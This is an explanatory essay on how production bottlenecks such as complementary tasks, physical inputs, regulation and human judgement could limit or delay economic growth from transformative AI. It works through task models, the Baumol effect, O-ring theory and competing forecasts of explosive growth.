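# Abundance versus bottlenecks: how production constraints could slow or distort the gains from transformative AI

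## What a production bottleneck is

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that can do enough of today's work that it could change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Economists and technologists disagree about how much richer it would make people. Their forecasts for the coming decades range from growth slightly above today's 2% a year to 30% a year or more, and even some forecasters at the low end expect AI to become very capable. Much of the dispute is about bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a scarce input that production needs and that limits output however plentiful the other inputs become. Examples can include electricity, building permits, clinical trials, and the attention of the person who has to approve the work. If few bottlenecks remain, transformative AI should bring abundance, meaning a large, broad fall in the human effort needed to produce goods and services,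 so that people can have far more of them. Some things will still become very cheap if many bottlenecks remain, but total output will rise slowly.

Computing is the standard example. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) notes that a desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, while US income per person has grown at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. At that rate, income about triples in 55 years, which is about one and a half doublings, compared with 26 or 27 for transistors. Jones's explanation is that although computers invert matrices very quickly, people must still decide "what matrix to invert" and which hypothesis to test.

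Jones (2025) also takes another explanation seriously in *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Federal Reserve. New ideas get harder to find, so growth might have slowed without computers, which may have helped keep it at 2%. Both explanations could be true, and steady 2% growth is consistent with either. To judge the first explanation, we need a way to work out how much a shortage of one thing holds back everything else.

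### Tasks, complements and substitutes

Growth economists often use a task model, which treats production as a set of tasks, such as tilling the soil, checking an invoice or welding a door, each done by people or by machines. Firms automate a task, switching it from people to machines, when machines become the cheaper way to do it. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use a version in which a machine can fully replace a worker within a task, but the tasks depend on one another. For example, a tractor can replace a ploughman, but extra ploughing can't replace the harvest.

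Two inputs are complements if producers need them together, so that more of one raises the value of the other, and substitutes if one can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), is the percentage by which producers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. If σ is 0.5, a 10% fall in one input's relative price leads producers to use only about 5% more of it relative to the other. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one. When σ is zero, producers must use the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes.

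Take an economy with two equally weighted tasks and one unit of each to begin with. Call the amounts x₁ and x₂. The usual formula for total output Y is

Y = (½·x₁^r + ½·x₂^r)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 0.5, r is −1 and the formula simplifies to Y = 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂). If machines raise the first task's output tenfold and the second task's output stays the same, total output becomes 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.82 times what it was. As the first task's output rises without limit, 1/x₁ approaches zero and Y approaches 2, so the tenfold rise already achieves 82% of the gain possible from improving this task alone. At σ = 2, the same tenfold rise multiplies total output by about 4.3, and further rises keep increasing it without limit.

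| σ | Total output after a tenfold rise in one task | Total output after an infinite rise | Plentiful task's cost share after the tenfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 times | 1.35 times | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 1.82 times | 2 times | 9% |
| 0.9 | 2.94 times | 512 times | 44% |
| 1 | 3.16 times | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 times | no limit | 76% |

In the row for 0.9, output still has a ceiling because σ is below one, but a 512-fold ceiling would not be a practical concern for a very long time. Knowing that tasks are complements is therefore of little use without also knowing how strong the complementarity is. Jones and Tonetti give a general formula for the ceiling. If a set of tasks starts with a fraction s of total spending, making those tasks infinitely productive multiplies output by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)). Setting both s and σ to one half gives the doubling above.

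The last column shows the cost share, the fraction of total spending that goes to one input, task or sector. At σ = 0.5 the plentiful task's share drops from 50% to about 9%, because its price falls by some 97% while its quantity rises only tenfold. The amount of the other task has not changed, but it now accounts for 91% of a larger total, so whoever performs it earns 3.3 times as much for the same work. This is what Jones means by describing bottlenecks as the source of scarcity and perhaps of high returns.

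Computers have followed this pattern since 2000. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US private business income paid to information technology fell from around 4.3% to 3.0%, even as computers spread throughout the economy. This fall is what we would expect if σ is below one, but we can't infer the size of σ from it because two forces affect the share at once. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that giving machines new tasks raises their share of income, while making them more plentiful at their existing tasks lowers it. The fall shows only that the second force was stronger over those years.

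Joseph Zeira's influential early task model, published in 1998, multiplied the tasks together, which amounts to setting σ at one rather than below it. In that model, more automation means permanently faster growth and a rising share of income for the owners of machines. Aghion and colleagues object that the growth rate and that share were both fairly stable in the United States for most of the twentieth century, and they reproduce that stability by making tasks complements. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo reproduce it by instead assuming that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. The historical record is therefore a reason to doubt σ = 1 in the simplest model, but weaker evidence for any particular value below one.

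σ can also differ between a single firm and the whole economy. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, so no firm can substitute one input for another. The economy as a whole still allows some substitution, with σ between zero and one, because firms differ in the proportions they need and the mix of firms can shift. A lack of room for substitution in one factory therefore doesn't show that the whole economy has none.

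### The Baumol effect

The idea that activities with slow productivity growth come to dominate an economy's costs is older than the task model. The Princeton economist William Baumol developed it with William Bowen in a 1960s study of live performance and generalised it soon after. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) observes that a half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour to perform, and that neither critics nor audiences would welcome an attempt to use less.

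Baumol divides the economy into two sectors. Output per hour of work grows steadily in the "progressive" sector and stays flat in the other. Wages in the two move together in the long run, since people can leave one sector for the other. Suppose productivity and wages in manufacturing both rise by 2% a year. A factory's cost per unit stays the same, because each hour of work costs more but produces more. An orchestra has to match the wage increases without any gain in output per hour, so its cost per concert rises by 2% a year and doubles in 35 years. This rise in the price and cost share of slow sectors as productivity grows faster elsewhere is called the Baumol effect, or cost disease.

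The effect on the slow sector depends on demand. If buyers cut back as the price rises, the activity shrinks into a luxury or disappears. Baumol's examples include hand-worked furniture and the great country house. If buyers keep buying, as with education, the slow sector employs a growing share of the workforce. Baumol proves that if a society keeps the outputs of the two sectors in fixed proportion and its workforce is constant, its growth rate falls towards zero. If workers are evenly split at the start and productivity in the fast sector grows 2% a year, his formula gives total growth of 1% in the first year and 0.24% a century later.

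The two-task example above left out this movement of workers, which loosens the bottleneck but doesn't remove it. If the same people can do either task and switch freely, then at σ = 0.5 a tenfold productivity gain at one task multiplies total output by 2.3 instead of 1.8. An infinite gain quadruples output instead of doubling it, because nearly everyone ends up working on the slow task.

Coey (2025), in an essay warning against arguments from cost disease, describes an economy that makes only houses and computer code and needs them one for one. Half the workers start in each trade. As coding becomes more productive, workers move into building until almost all of them are there, output of both goods has doubled, and growth stops. Coey argues that people could be far richer even with a growth rate near zero, because the statistics weight each sector's growth by its share of spending, and spending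 on code falls to almost nothing. The accounting is correct, but the example does not show people becoming far richer, since they end up with twice what they had. Coey also concedes in a footnote that accumulated growth does track living standards if people divide their spending the same way at every income. The stronger claim holds only if the statistics miss some gains, as they largely missed the fall in the cost of lighting, or if tastes change as people get richer.

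Coey's other point, that people can change substitutability itself, seems harder to answer. The more expensive the slow sector's output becomes, the more an inventor can earn by finding a substitute for it. Baumol also noted that the mass media had created close substitutes for live performance, with spectacular gains in productivity. The horn quintet still takes five players half an hour to perform, but a recording of it can reach any number of listeners.

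### The O-ring theory

The bottlenecks described so far concern quantity, but Michael Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) deals with quality. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather caused one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, to malfunction.

Kremer gives each task a quality q, the expected fraction of the product's full value that remains after a worker does that task, and multiplies the qualities together. If a product needs ten tasks and each worker achieves 0.95, the expected value is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60% of the maximum. If nine tasks are done flawlessly and one has a quality of 0.5, the product loses half its expected value. Kremer also assumes that a firm cannot make up for low quality by hiring more workers, so two mediocre chefs cannot replace one good one.

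Multiplication is technically the σ = 1 case again. The ceiling exists because quality stops at 100%, so a machine that already does its own task perfectly cannot add more value. The theory also implies that improving any one task is worth more when the others are done well. Raising one task from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 3.5 percentage points of full value if the other nine are at 0.90, and 8.2 points if they are at 0.99.

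*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to AI. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the remaining tasks and does them better, which changes the return to automating them as well. So we can't estimate AI's effect on a job by listing its tasks and adding up the ones a machine could do. More generally, growth economists use "weak link" for a task that is essential to production but improves slowly, and so holds back the whole.

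### A higher level and a faster rate

In the two-task example at σ = 0.5, an infinite improvement in one task doubles the level of output once and adds nothing after that. This differs from a rise in the growth rate, whose effect on output keeps compounding.

Over a short period, a one-time gain can look the same as permanently faster growth. If AI gradually made one of the two tasks free over 15 years, and nothing else changed, income would double. Growth would average 4.7% a year, well over twice the historical rate, and then stop. In year ten, no one could tell from national income alone whether growth had permanently sped up or the economy was two-thirds of the way through a one-time gain. Even the fourfold gain that comes when workers can switch tasks is only what 2% annual growth produces in 70 years.

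Explosive growth means growth of roughly 20 to 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Over fifteen years, 20% growth multiplies income by about 15, and 30% growth by about 51. At σ = 0.5, no single improvement to half the economy's tasks raises income by nearly that much. Growth can stay that high only if machines keep taking over the tasks that still limit output. The limiting case is full automation, in which machines can do every essential task at no more than the human cost. Output then no longer depends on a fixed supply of human labour, and machines can produce more machines.

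### Where the bottlenecks might lie

The inputs in dispute fall into four groups, and different things would loosen each.

Complementary tasks are those that machines cannot yet do well or cheaply. Jones and Tonetti's examples are running a kindergarten classroom, rewiring a renovated building, and helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Better AI and robots would directly reduce the number of these tasks.

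Physical inputs include energy, chips, minerals and land. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. People can expand the supply of many other physical inputs, but only by building power stations, mines and factories, so the limit is often time.

Rules include permits, licences and mandatory trials. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, list regulatory approval, physical experiments and human adoption among the constraints that would slow innovation even with unlimited machine intelligence. A legislature can change a rule quickly if it chooses to, but some delay would remain, because a drug trial also has to wait for patients' bodies to respond.

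Human judgement covers deciding what to make, checking whether the result is good, and answering for it if it is not. A variant of Kremer's model suggests that skilled people might keep the last stages of a process for themselves because a mistake there ruins all the earlier work. Rembrandt's assistants, for example, prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt did the face and hands. Whether machines could take over this judgement depends partly on their ability and partly on whether people would accept them in that role.

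There are three main positions on how these constraints will affect growth. Those who expect explosive growth think machines will come to do every essential task, including physical work, and that output will then grow as fast as machines can multiply and improve. Those who stress weak links, as Jones and Tonetti do in their model, think some tasks will still depend on people, whose productivity improves slowly, and that these tasks will hold back growth for decades even after machines have taken over most of the others. A third group thinks the pace depends mainly on how quickly firms reorganise and what customers want to buy. They point out that electricity and computers took about 50 years to change the economy.

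Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the gap between economists and AI researchers to weak links. The two sides agree more on theory than their forecasts suggest, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over the last task. The two sides disagree about whether that will happen and how long the last few tasks will take to automate.

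## The case for explosive growth once machines can do all work

A society can use its output to make more lorries but not more drivers, so a shortage of drivers limits what extra lorries can add. The case for explosive growth rests on machines becoming able to do the driving and every other essential task, because a society could then use its output to make more machine drivers as well as more lorries.

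### How machines could multiply

An economy with a fixed workforce might have $500 billion of machines and buildings and produce $100 billion a year. If it invests a quarter of its output, or $25 billion, it exactly replaces the 5% of its capital that wears out each year, so the capital stock stays the same size. Doubling that stock would raise output by only 26% under the standard formula for a rich economy, in which about a third of income goes to capital. Investment would rise to about $31 billion but wear would rise to $50 billion, so the capital stock would shrink back towards its old size. Growth can continue only if inventions keep making each worker more productive, and Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put the pace of that improvement at about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution.

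Suppose instead that machines can do everything the workers do. Doubling the machines now doubles the workforce as well, so output also doubles. It has become proportional to capital:

Y = BK,

where K is the stock of machines and B is the output that one unit of machinery produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the stock of machines grows at the rate

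g = sB − δ,

and output grows with it. Latham-Proença (2026), in *Catch-up growth after AI*, gives an example with an investment share of 25%, depreciation of 5% and a B of 0.92, meaning that a dollar of machinery produces 92 cents of output a year. Growth is then 0.25 × 0.92 − 0.05, or 18% a year, and the economy doubles about every four years instead of every 35. It needs no new inventions to keep this up. If inventions also raise B, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

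| Share of output invested (s) | Yearly output per dollar of machinery (B) | Depreciation (δ) | Growth (g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $0.20 | 5% | 0% |
| 25% | $0.50 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 25% | $0.92 | 5% | 18% |
| 56% | $0.50 | 10% | 18% |
| 25% | $1.40 | 5% | 30% |

The fourth row uses values from a simulation by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, the source of Latham-Proença's 18% figure. In the first row, machines do all the work and the economy still doesn't grow, because the machines cost too much for what they produce. Explosive growth therefore requires machines that are cheap as well as capable. Latham-Proença admits to having no credible estimate of B for a capital stock that would have to include robots, data centres, power systems, factories and mines. However, economists can estimate how fast such a stock could grow by using input-output tables, which record what each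 industry buys from the others.

Trammell and Korinek argue that if machines can do all work at some cost, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying, even if they stay expensive. Suppose a machine that can replace a worker costs $1 million a year and the worker earns $60,000. Nobody will buy the machine at first, but if wages grow by 2% a year, they will pass $1 million in about 140 years. If the machine's cost falls, it will be worth buying sooner. This argument is stronger against the claim that full automation will never pay than against the claim that it won't pay this century.

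Land and other natural resources could still limit growth, since machines can't copy them. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income today. If that share stays at 5% after full automation, their formula implies that the pace of invention that now gives 2% growth would give about 27%. Growth would be faster because the shortage of land would limit the gains from extra machines much less than the shortage of labour does now. This estimate assumes that the share stays constant, which is again the σ = 1 case. If σ between land and machines is below one, land's share will rise and growth will eventually slow. Trammell and Korinek accept this but don't expect it in the foreseeable future.

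### Automating production and automating research

In a review whose final version appeared in 2026, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone would greatly raise growth under almost any standard assumptions, but automating research alone might not. Many forecasts of explosive growth instead start with AI that does research and improves itself.

Ideas get harder to find, which limits how much automating research alone can speed up growth. Estimates by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues imply that a lasting 1% rise in research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about a third of 1%. If machines do all the research while people still do essential production work, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. Those machines improve technology by a further third of 1%, which leads to another ninth of 1%,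 and so on. The gains add up to 1.5%, so automating research makes growth 50% faster, but growth doesn't keep accelerating because each round adds less than the last.

If machines also do the production, extra output can go into building machines that produce still more, so research effort can grow even without new ideas. In Trammell and Korinek's equations, the growth rate then keeps rising, no matter how quickly ideas become harder to find, until natural resources become a constraint.

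They acknowledge that research on chips and software may have much better returns than research in general. If so, automated research could produce an explosion by itself, although research may have its own bottlenecks. Even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal if it led to the robots that automate production.

### Fast growth before the last task

Growth could be explosive for a while even if people keep some essential tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, an early systematic review of the arguments on both sides, calculate what happens if machines do most tasks at almost no cost and people move to the rest. The formula that gave a fourfold gain from automating half of all tasks at σ = 0.5 gives a 100-fold gain from automating 90%. That is growth of 26% a year if spread over 20 years, or 12% a year over 40. If σ is only one third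 and people keep a quarter of the tasks, output still rises eightfold, or 23% a year if spread over a decade.

These calculations assume unlimited machine labour, but Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware then available could run at most 100 million simulated workers. So they also worked out how cheap an artificial worker would have to be for growth to pass 30% a year without any new inventions. At 2023 prices, and if the human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hardware to match one worker costs around $15,000. Growth then passes 30% as long as people invest at least a fifth of output. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, growth that fast looks unlikely until hardware gets cheaper. Neither calculation includes the cost of robots.

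The review then considers nine objections, among them regulation, slow automation, scarce land and energy, and customers who prefer human-made goods. Erdil and Besiroglu judge each one unlikely or very unlikely to block explosive growth. Even so, if each had an independent 10% chance of being decisive, there would be a 61% chance that at least one was. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are correlated, since several need σ to be very low. They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work, and that putting the chance below 20% is unreasonable.

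In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65% once AI can do most or all tasks, and the economist Matt Clancy put it at 10 to 20%. Clancy points out that machines have already taken over unloading ships, assembling cars and doing arithmetic. In each case firms could add more machines and workers could move to other tasks, as the theory requires, but growth stayed at about 2%. He argues that growth will explode only if automation becomes much faster or reaches 100% of tasks.

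Besiroglu largely agrees, and expects both to happen. Earlier machines each automated a narrow job, and firms had to reorganise around them at great expense, whereas one general AI system could take over many jobs at once. Besiroglu also argues that automating the last tasks would bring the largest gains, because by then those tasks are holding back a huge number of productive machines. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula at σ = 0.5, automating the first 10% of tasks raises output by 23%, while going from 80% to 90% quadruples it. Steady progress in automation could therefore look unimpressive for a long time before growth took off. If so, the slow growth of the past is weaker evidence against an explosion than it first appears, but the theory is also hard to test in advance.

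The research organisation Epoch AI built a fuller model of this process in *GATE* (2025). In the model, investment pays for chips and for research that makes chips and software more efficient. The resulting computing power trains AI that can do more tasks, and runs more "digital workers" on the tasks AI can already do. Part of the extra output then pays for more chips. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that growth in the model passes 20% a year with only 30% of tasks automated, even though σ is about 0.6. Growth above 30% requires automating around 50 to 70% of tasks. They also ran the model with three extra frictions: developers who capture only part of the value of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who can't switch tasks. Growth still reached 12% when machines could do 40% of tasks.

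Growth can be this fast while people still do most of the work, but it can't last unless automation continues. By Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, making 30% of tasks free at a σ of 0.6 can multiply output by at most about 2.5, which is only five years of growth at 20%. Automation continues in the model because the model assumes that enough computing power will automate any task. Epoch AI acknowledges another generous assumption, that AI can replace people at physical work without robots.

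Some of the results are hard to believe. Potlogea and Ho call their own default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, and the model's ideal AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, about 50 times the commitment to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. On the other hand, the model leaves out AI's contribution to technology outside computing, which would raise growth further. It's reasonable to conclude from *GATE* that moderate complementarity doesn't prevent explosive growth when automation is fast and machine workers are plentiful, but the model is much weaker evidence about whether automation will be that fast.

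### Why every bottleneck task would go to machines

The models above either assume that automation reaches the last task or show what happens if it gets close. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) instead derives the automation of essential work from two premises. The first is that some finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work. For physical work, "computing power" includes the energy that computers need to control machinery. The second premise is that total computing power grows without limit.

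Restrepo defines a bottleneck more strictly than usual. Work is a bottleneck if output can't grow indefinitely unless the amount of that work or its marginal value does too. Possible examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, advancing science and keeping order. Work is supplementary if output can grow indefinitely while both its amount and marginal value stay bounded. Restrepo's candidates include crafts, literature, hospitality, judicial work and academic economics.

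The proof can be explained by supposing that people alone keep supplying some bottleneck task. As computing power expands, output grows and the economy needs more of the task, but the number of people is fixed, so the price of an hour of this work rises without limit. A computer could do the same hour's work with a finite amount of computing power, and the price of computing power doesn't rise without limit, so the computer eventually becomes cheaper and firms switch. Firms therefore eventually automate every bottleneck task. People may keep some supplementary work permanently, because its price may never rise far enough to make automation worthwhile.

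Once machines share in all bottleneck work, a person who does an hour of it saves the computing power that would otherwise have done it. People and computers then contribute to a single pool. If all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the amount of computing power, H is the amount it would take to replace everyone's work, and A is the output from each unit. Output is therefore linear in computing power, much as it was linear in capital before. Before full automation, computers and people multiplied one another's value. Now their contributions simply add.

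Suppose there are ten workers, that replacing each one takes 100 units of computing power, and that each unit produces $1 of output. With 9,000 units, output is $10,000 and the workers together earn $1,000, or 10%. With 99,000 units, output is $100,000 and the workers still earn $1,000, or 1%. Each wage stays at $100 because no firm will pay a worker more than the computing power to replace them would cost, and competition between firms stops wages falling below that. As computing power grows, the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work, tends to zero even though nobody's pay has fallen. People in supplementary jobs earn less than their replacement cost, because firms would automate their jobs if they earned more.

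Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as they were before AI. The workforce could set up a zone without AI and produce what it used to produce, so in a competitive market it would not collectively earn less than that. The proof assumes that people and computers are the only scarce inputs. If land is scarce too, the zone has to compete with machines for it. Trammell and Korinek find that wages can then tend to zero if machines are perfect replacements for workers. Restrepo accepts this but shows that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise.

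Output in the theorem grows only as fast as computing power, and Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given, so the theorem doesn't by itself imply growth of 30%. When machines also do the scientific work, output grows somewhat faster than computing power, but it still doesn't explode unless computing power does. The theorem also doesn't give a date, so it is little help in predicting wages in 2030.

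### Tasks that stay too expensive

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, begin by strengthening the growth result. In their version, machines only need to do some set of tasks that is sufficient for output to keep growing, rather than every task. For example, it is hard to see how a computer could replace an athlete, since spectators want to watch human effort, but the economy can grow without more athletes.

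Thompson and colleagues' main doubts concern the supply of computing power. The quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. Better algorithms can make up for slower hardware progress, and they report that algorithmic progress in language models from 2014 to 2023 was equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in computing power. But algorithms have theoretical limits too. If both kinds of progress slowed, each increase in computing power would require a proportional increase in spending, and firms might find people cheaper than machines for a long time. They cite a 2024 estimate that human workers would remain cheaper for decades at many tasks computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

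They also question whether doubling computers and people would double output, since production needs minerals, space and energy too. As people get richer, they shift their spending towards services such as health care, education and entertainment. This could be a problem for Restrepo's distinction, because work that seems supplementary at today's incomes might make up much more of what people want at higher incomes.

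Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, disputes the premise that every task can be automated with a finite amount of computing power. Moravec's paradox is the observation that perception and movement, which people find easy, take far more computing power than mathematics and logic, which they find hard. People will keep doing an essential physical task if it is impossible to automate, or if automating it takes a very large amount of computing power and computing power eventually stops growing. Bara shows that even one such task keeps their share of income above zero.

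In Bara's numerical example, half of spending goes to cognitive work and half to physical work, and the physical work takes ten million times as much computing power to automate. Computing power grows by about 22% a year, so machines take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after about 92. The labour share falls from 100% to 50%, stays there for eighty years, and then falls to zero. A very high but finite computing requirement therefore delays Restrepo's result without overturning it. The delay would be shorter if computing power grew faster. Trammell and Korinek report that the computing power of Nvidia's chips has doubled about every ten months in recent years, and at that pace machines would take over the physical work after 22 years instead of 92.

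An infinite cost is hard to defend, because people do physical work with brains and bodies that use finite amounts of computation and energy. Bara's example is also more informative about the labour share than about growth. It sets σ between cognitive and physical work at one, so output keeps growing at about 10% a year through the eighty years in which people do all the physical work. The remaining physical tasks could stop an explosion only if σ were below one.

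### Which tasks have to run out

The case for lasting explosive growth requires machines to take over every essential job, though not every job. The most common objection is that people will keep inventing new work for themselves, as they always have. Trammell and Korinek answer that people have a finite set of physical and mental abilities, so a machine that matched all of them could do the new work too.

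Automating the production of machines would not be enough to make consumption grow explosively. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines can build more machines unaided but people remain essential for making what consumers buy. The stock of machines explodes, but if σ between machines and people is below one in the production of consumer goods and services, consumption grows only as fast as people's productivity.

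Partial automation could still bring rapid growth for a time. Latham-Proença puts growth at 12.1% a year if machines take over three quarters of the tasks that people now do, and 7.7% if they take over half, though both figures depend on the author's choice of curve between 2% and 18% growth. In the same model, returns to capital keep diminishing as long as people do any necessary task. Output becomes proportional to capital only when machines do all the necessary tasks, which requires them to be cheap enough for firms to use.

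## The case that unautomated tasks hold growth back

Economists who stress weak links study the period before full automation, when machines do 80%, 95% or even 99.9% of tasks and people do the rest. They argue that this period could be long, and that growth could look fairly ordinary for much of it.

### Steady growth with almost everything automated

Aghion and colleagues showed in 2019 that an economy can approach complete automation without a rise in its growth rate. If machines take over the same fraction of the remaining human tasks every year and the workforce doesn't shrink, more people are available for each task that is left. Those tasks limit output, so output rises as more people work on them.

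The formula behind the fourfold gain from automating half of all tasks at σ = 0.5 also gives the size of this effect. If people do a fraction h of all tasks and are equally good at each, concentrating on those tasks multiplies the workforce's effectiveness by (1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)). When h shrinks by x% a year, that multiplier grows by about x/(1 − σ)% a year. At σ = 0.3, growth is therefore 2% a year if machines take over 1.4% of the remaining human tasks each year. If people did everything at the start, machines would do 99.9% of tasks after five centuries, and growth would still be 2%.

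Machine owners' share of income can also stay constant, well below 100%. Aghion and colleagues add that, by the same reasoning, automating research with AI may not cause explosive growth if some steps of research stay hard to improve.

The result depends on machines taking over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. If they took over a constant number each year, that number would be a growing fraction of the tasks left, so growth would speed up and machines would be doing every task by a definite date. Theory can't settle which pattern is right, so researchers have to measure how fast tasks have actually been automated.

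### The gain from making some tasks free

Jones and Tonetti made that measurement in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They have revised its numbers several times and still call version 0.4, of 29 March 2026, preliminary. The model in that version has a fixed list of essential tasks, and new technology changes how those tasks are done rather than adding new ones. Farmers, for example, have always had to till the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti avoid adding new tasks partly because one more essential task could easily reduce output when tasks are complements.

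Before measuring anything, they work out how much an economy could gain if some of its tasks became infinitely productive overnight. Put those tasks in one group, with combined output P, and all the others in a second group, with output U. Total output Y then satisfies

Y^r = a·P^r + b·U^r, where r = (σ − 1)/σ,

and a and b are fixed weights. In a competitive market, each group's cost share equals its term's share of the right-hand side. If the first group has cost share s, then b·U^r = (1 − s)·Y^r.

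Now let P become infinite. Because σ is below one, r is negative, so P^r falls to zero and the first term disappears. The new level of output, Y′, satisfies Y′^r = b·U^r = (1 − s)·Y^r. Taking the r-th root of both sides gives

Y′/Y = (1 − s)^(1/r) = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

When the cost share s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ), which equals s when σ = 0.5. Software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so at that value unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer.

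| Tasks that become infinitely productive | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of costs) | 1.005 times | 1.009 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| Half of all labour (33% of costs) | 1.11 times | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all costs | 1.19 times | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of all costs | 2.1 times | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

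The second row uses Jones and Tonetti's stand-in for cognitive work. About two thirds of GDP goes to labour, and they suppose that AI automates half of that. At σ = 0.3, their preferred value, they put the gain at about 18%, though the formula gives a little under 19%. Jones has since used a larger share for cognitive work. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports an illustration from the published version of Jones's essay in which replacing all cognitive labour automates 50% of the economy's inputs and raises GDP by 19%. The formula gives that result at σ = 0.2, but σ is uncertain, and raising it to 0.3 would nearly double the gain, to 35%.

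These figures assume that the people whose work AI has taken over contribute nothing elsewhere, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed. In the cognitive example, those people are half the workforce. If they all moved to the remaining human jobs and were as good at them as the people already there, the amount of labor in those jobs would double, and at σ = 0.3 the gain would be about 48% instead of 19%. Many office workers would make poor electricians, so the gain in the first few years would probably be between the two.

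The same goes for the figure of 3.6 in the last row, which Jones and Tonetti use for an economy that automates 95% of its tasks and then stops. They estimate that machines already did 81% of tasks in US private business in 2023 and received 42% of the income. If machines took over 95% of tasks and became infinitely productive at them, and people moved freely into the remaining 5%, the production function in their own simulations implies that output would rise by a factor of about 8.5. Spread over 20 years, this one-time gain would mean growth of 11% a year.

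When tasks are complements, damage to one can also sharply reduce total output, and Jones argues that weak links may therefore speed up AI's risks while slowing its benefits. In the earlier two-task economy at σ = 0.5, a tenfold rise in one task's output increases total output by 82%, while a tenfold fall reduces it by 82%. Using AI to hack the financial system would require breaking only one link, whereas making everyone much richer requires strengthening nearly all of them.

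### How much past growth came from automation

To find out how fast machines have been taking over, Jones and Tonetti break down the growth of total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Their breakdown is

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

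"Machine improvement" is how fast machines get better at the tasks they already do, and "human improvement" is the same for people. The baseline is human improvement plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better products.

They estimate the baseline first. The effectiveness of the workforce as a whole grew by 2.3% a year. Machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, which crowded workers into fewer tasks. By the x/(1 − σ) rule, this crowding accounts for 2.4 points a year at σ = 0.3, leaving a baseline of −0.1%. TFP grew by 1.2% a year, so the rest must have come from machines. With an average capital share of 35%, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

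A baseline of roughly zero is compatible with people having learned more since 1950, because official statisticians count rising education separately, before they calculate TFP. Jones and Tonetti compare a college graduate today who has no computer with a graduate in 1950, and conclude that the difference in how well they invert matrices or write essays is probably small.

Given the other inputs, −0.1% is an upper bound on the baseline and 3.6 points is a lower bound on the gap, because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate tasks that use more labour than average. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at the things people find hard. They estimate a gap of at least 3.2 points in every industry they examine, including 9.5 points in computers and 8.5 in retail.

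Switching from a worker to a machine therefore adds nothing to productivity at first. A firm switches when the two cost the same, say $100 each, so it saves nothing that day. The gains come later, because machines improve faster than workers. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker's would have, it will be about twice as high after 20 years.

Jones and Tonetti then ask what would have happened if machines had kept improving at the same pace after 1950 but had never taken on another task. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. TFP would have risen by about 12% over those 73 years, whereas it actually rose 2.4-fold. Machines would have become extremely good at the third of tasks they did in 1950, so capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, and further improvements to those machines would barely have raised TFP.

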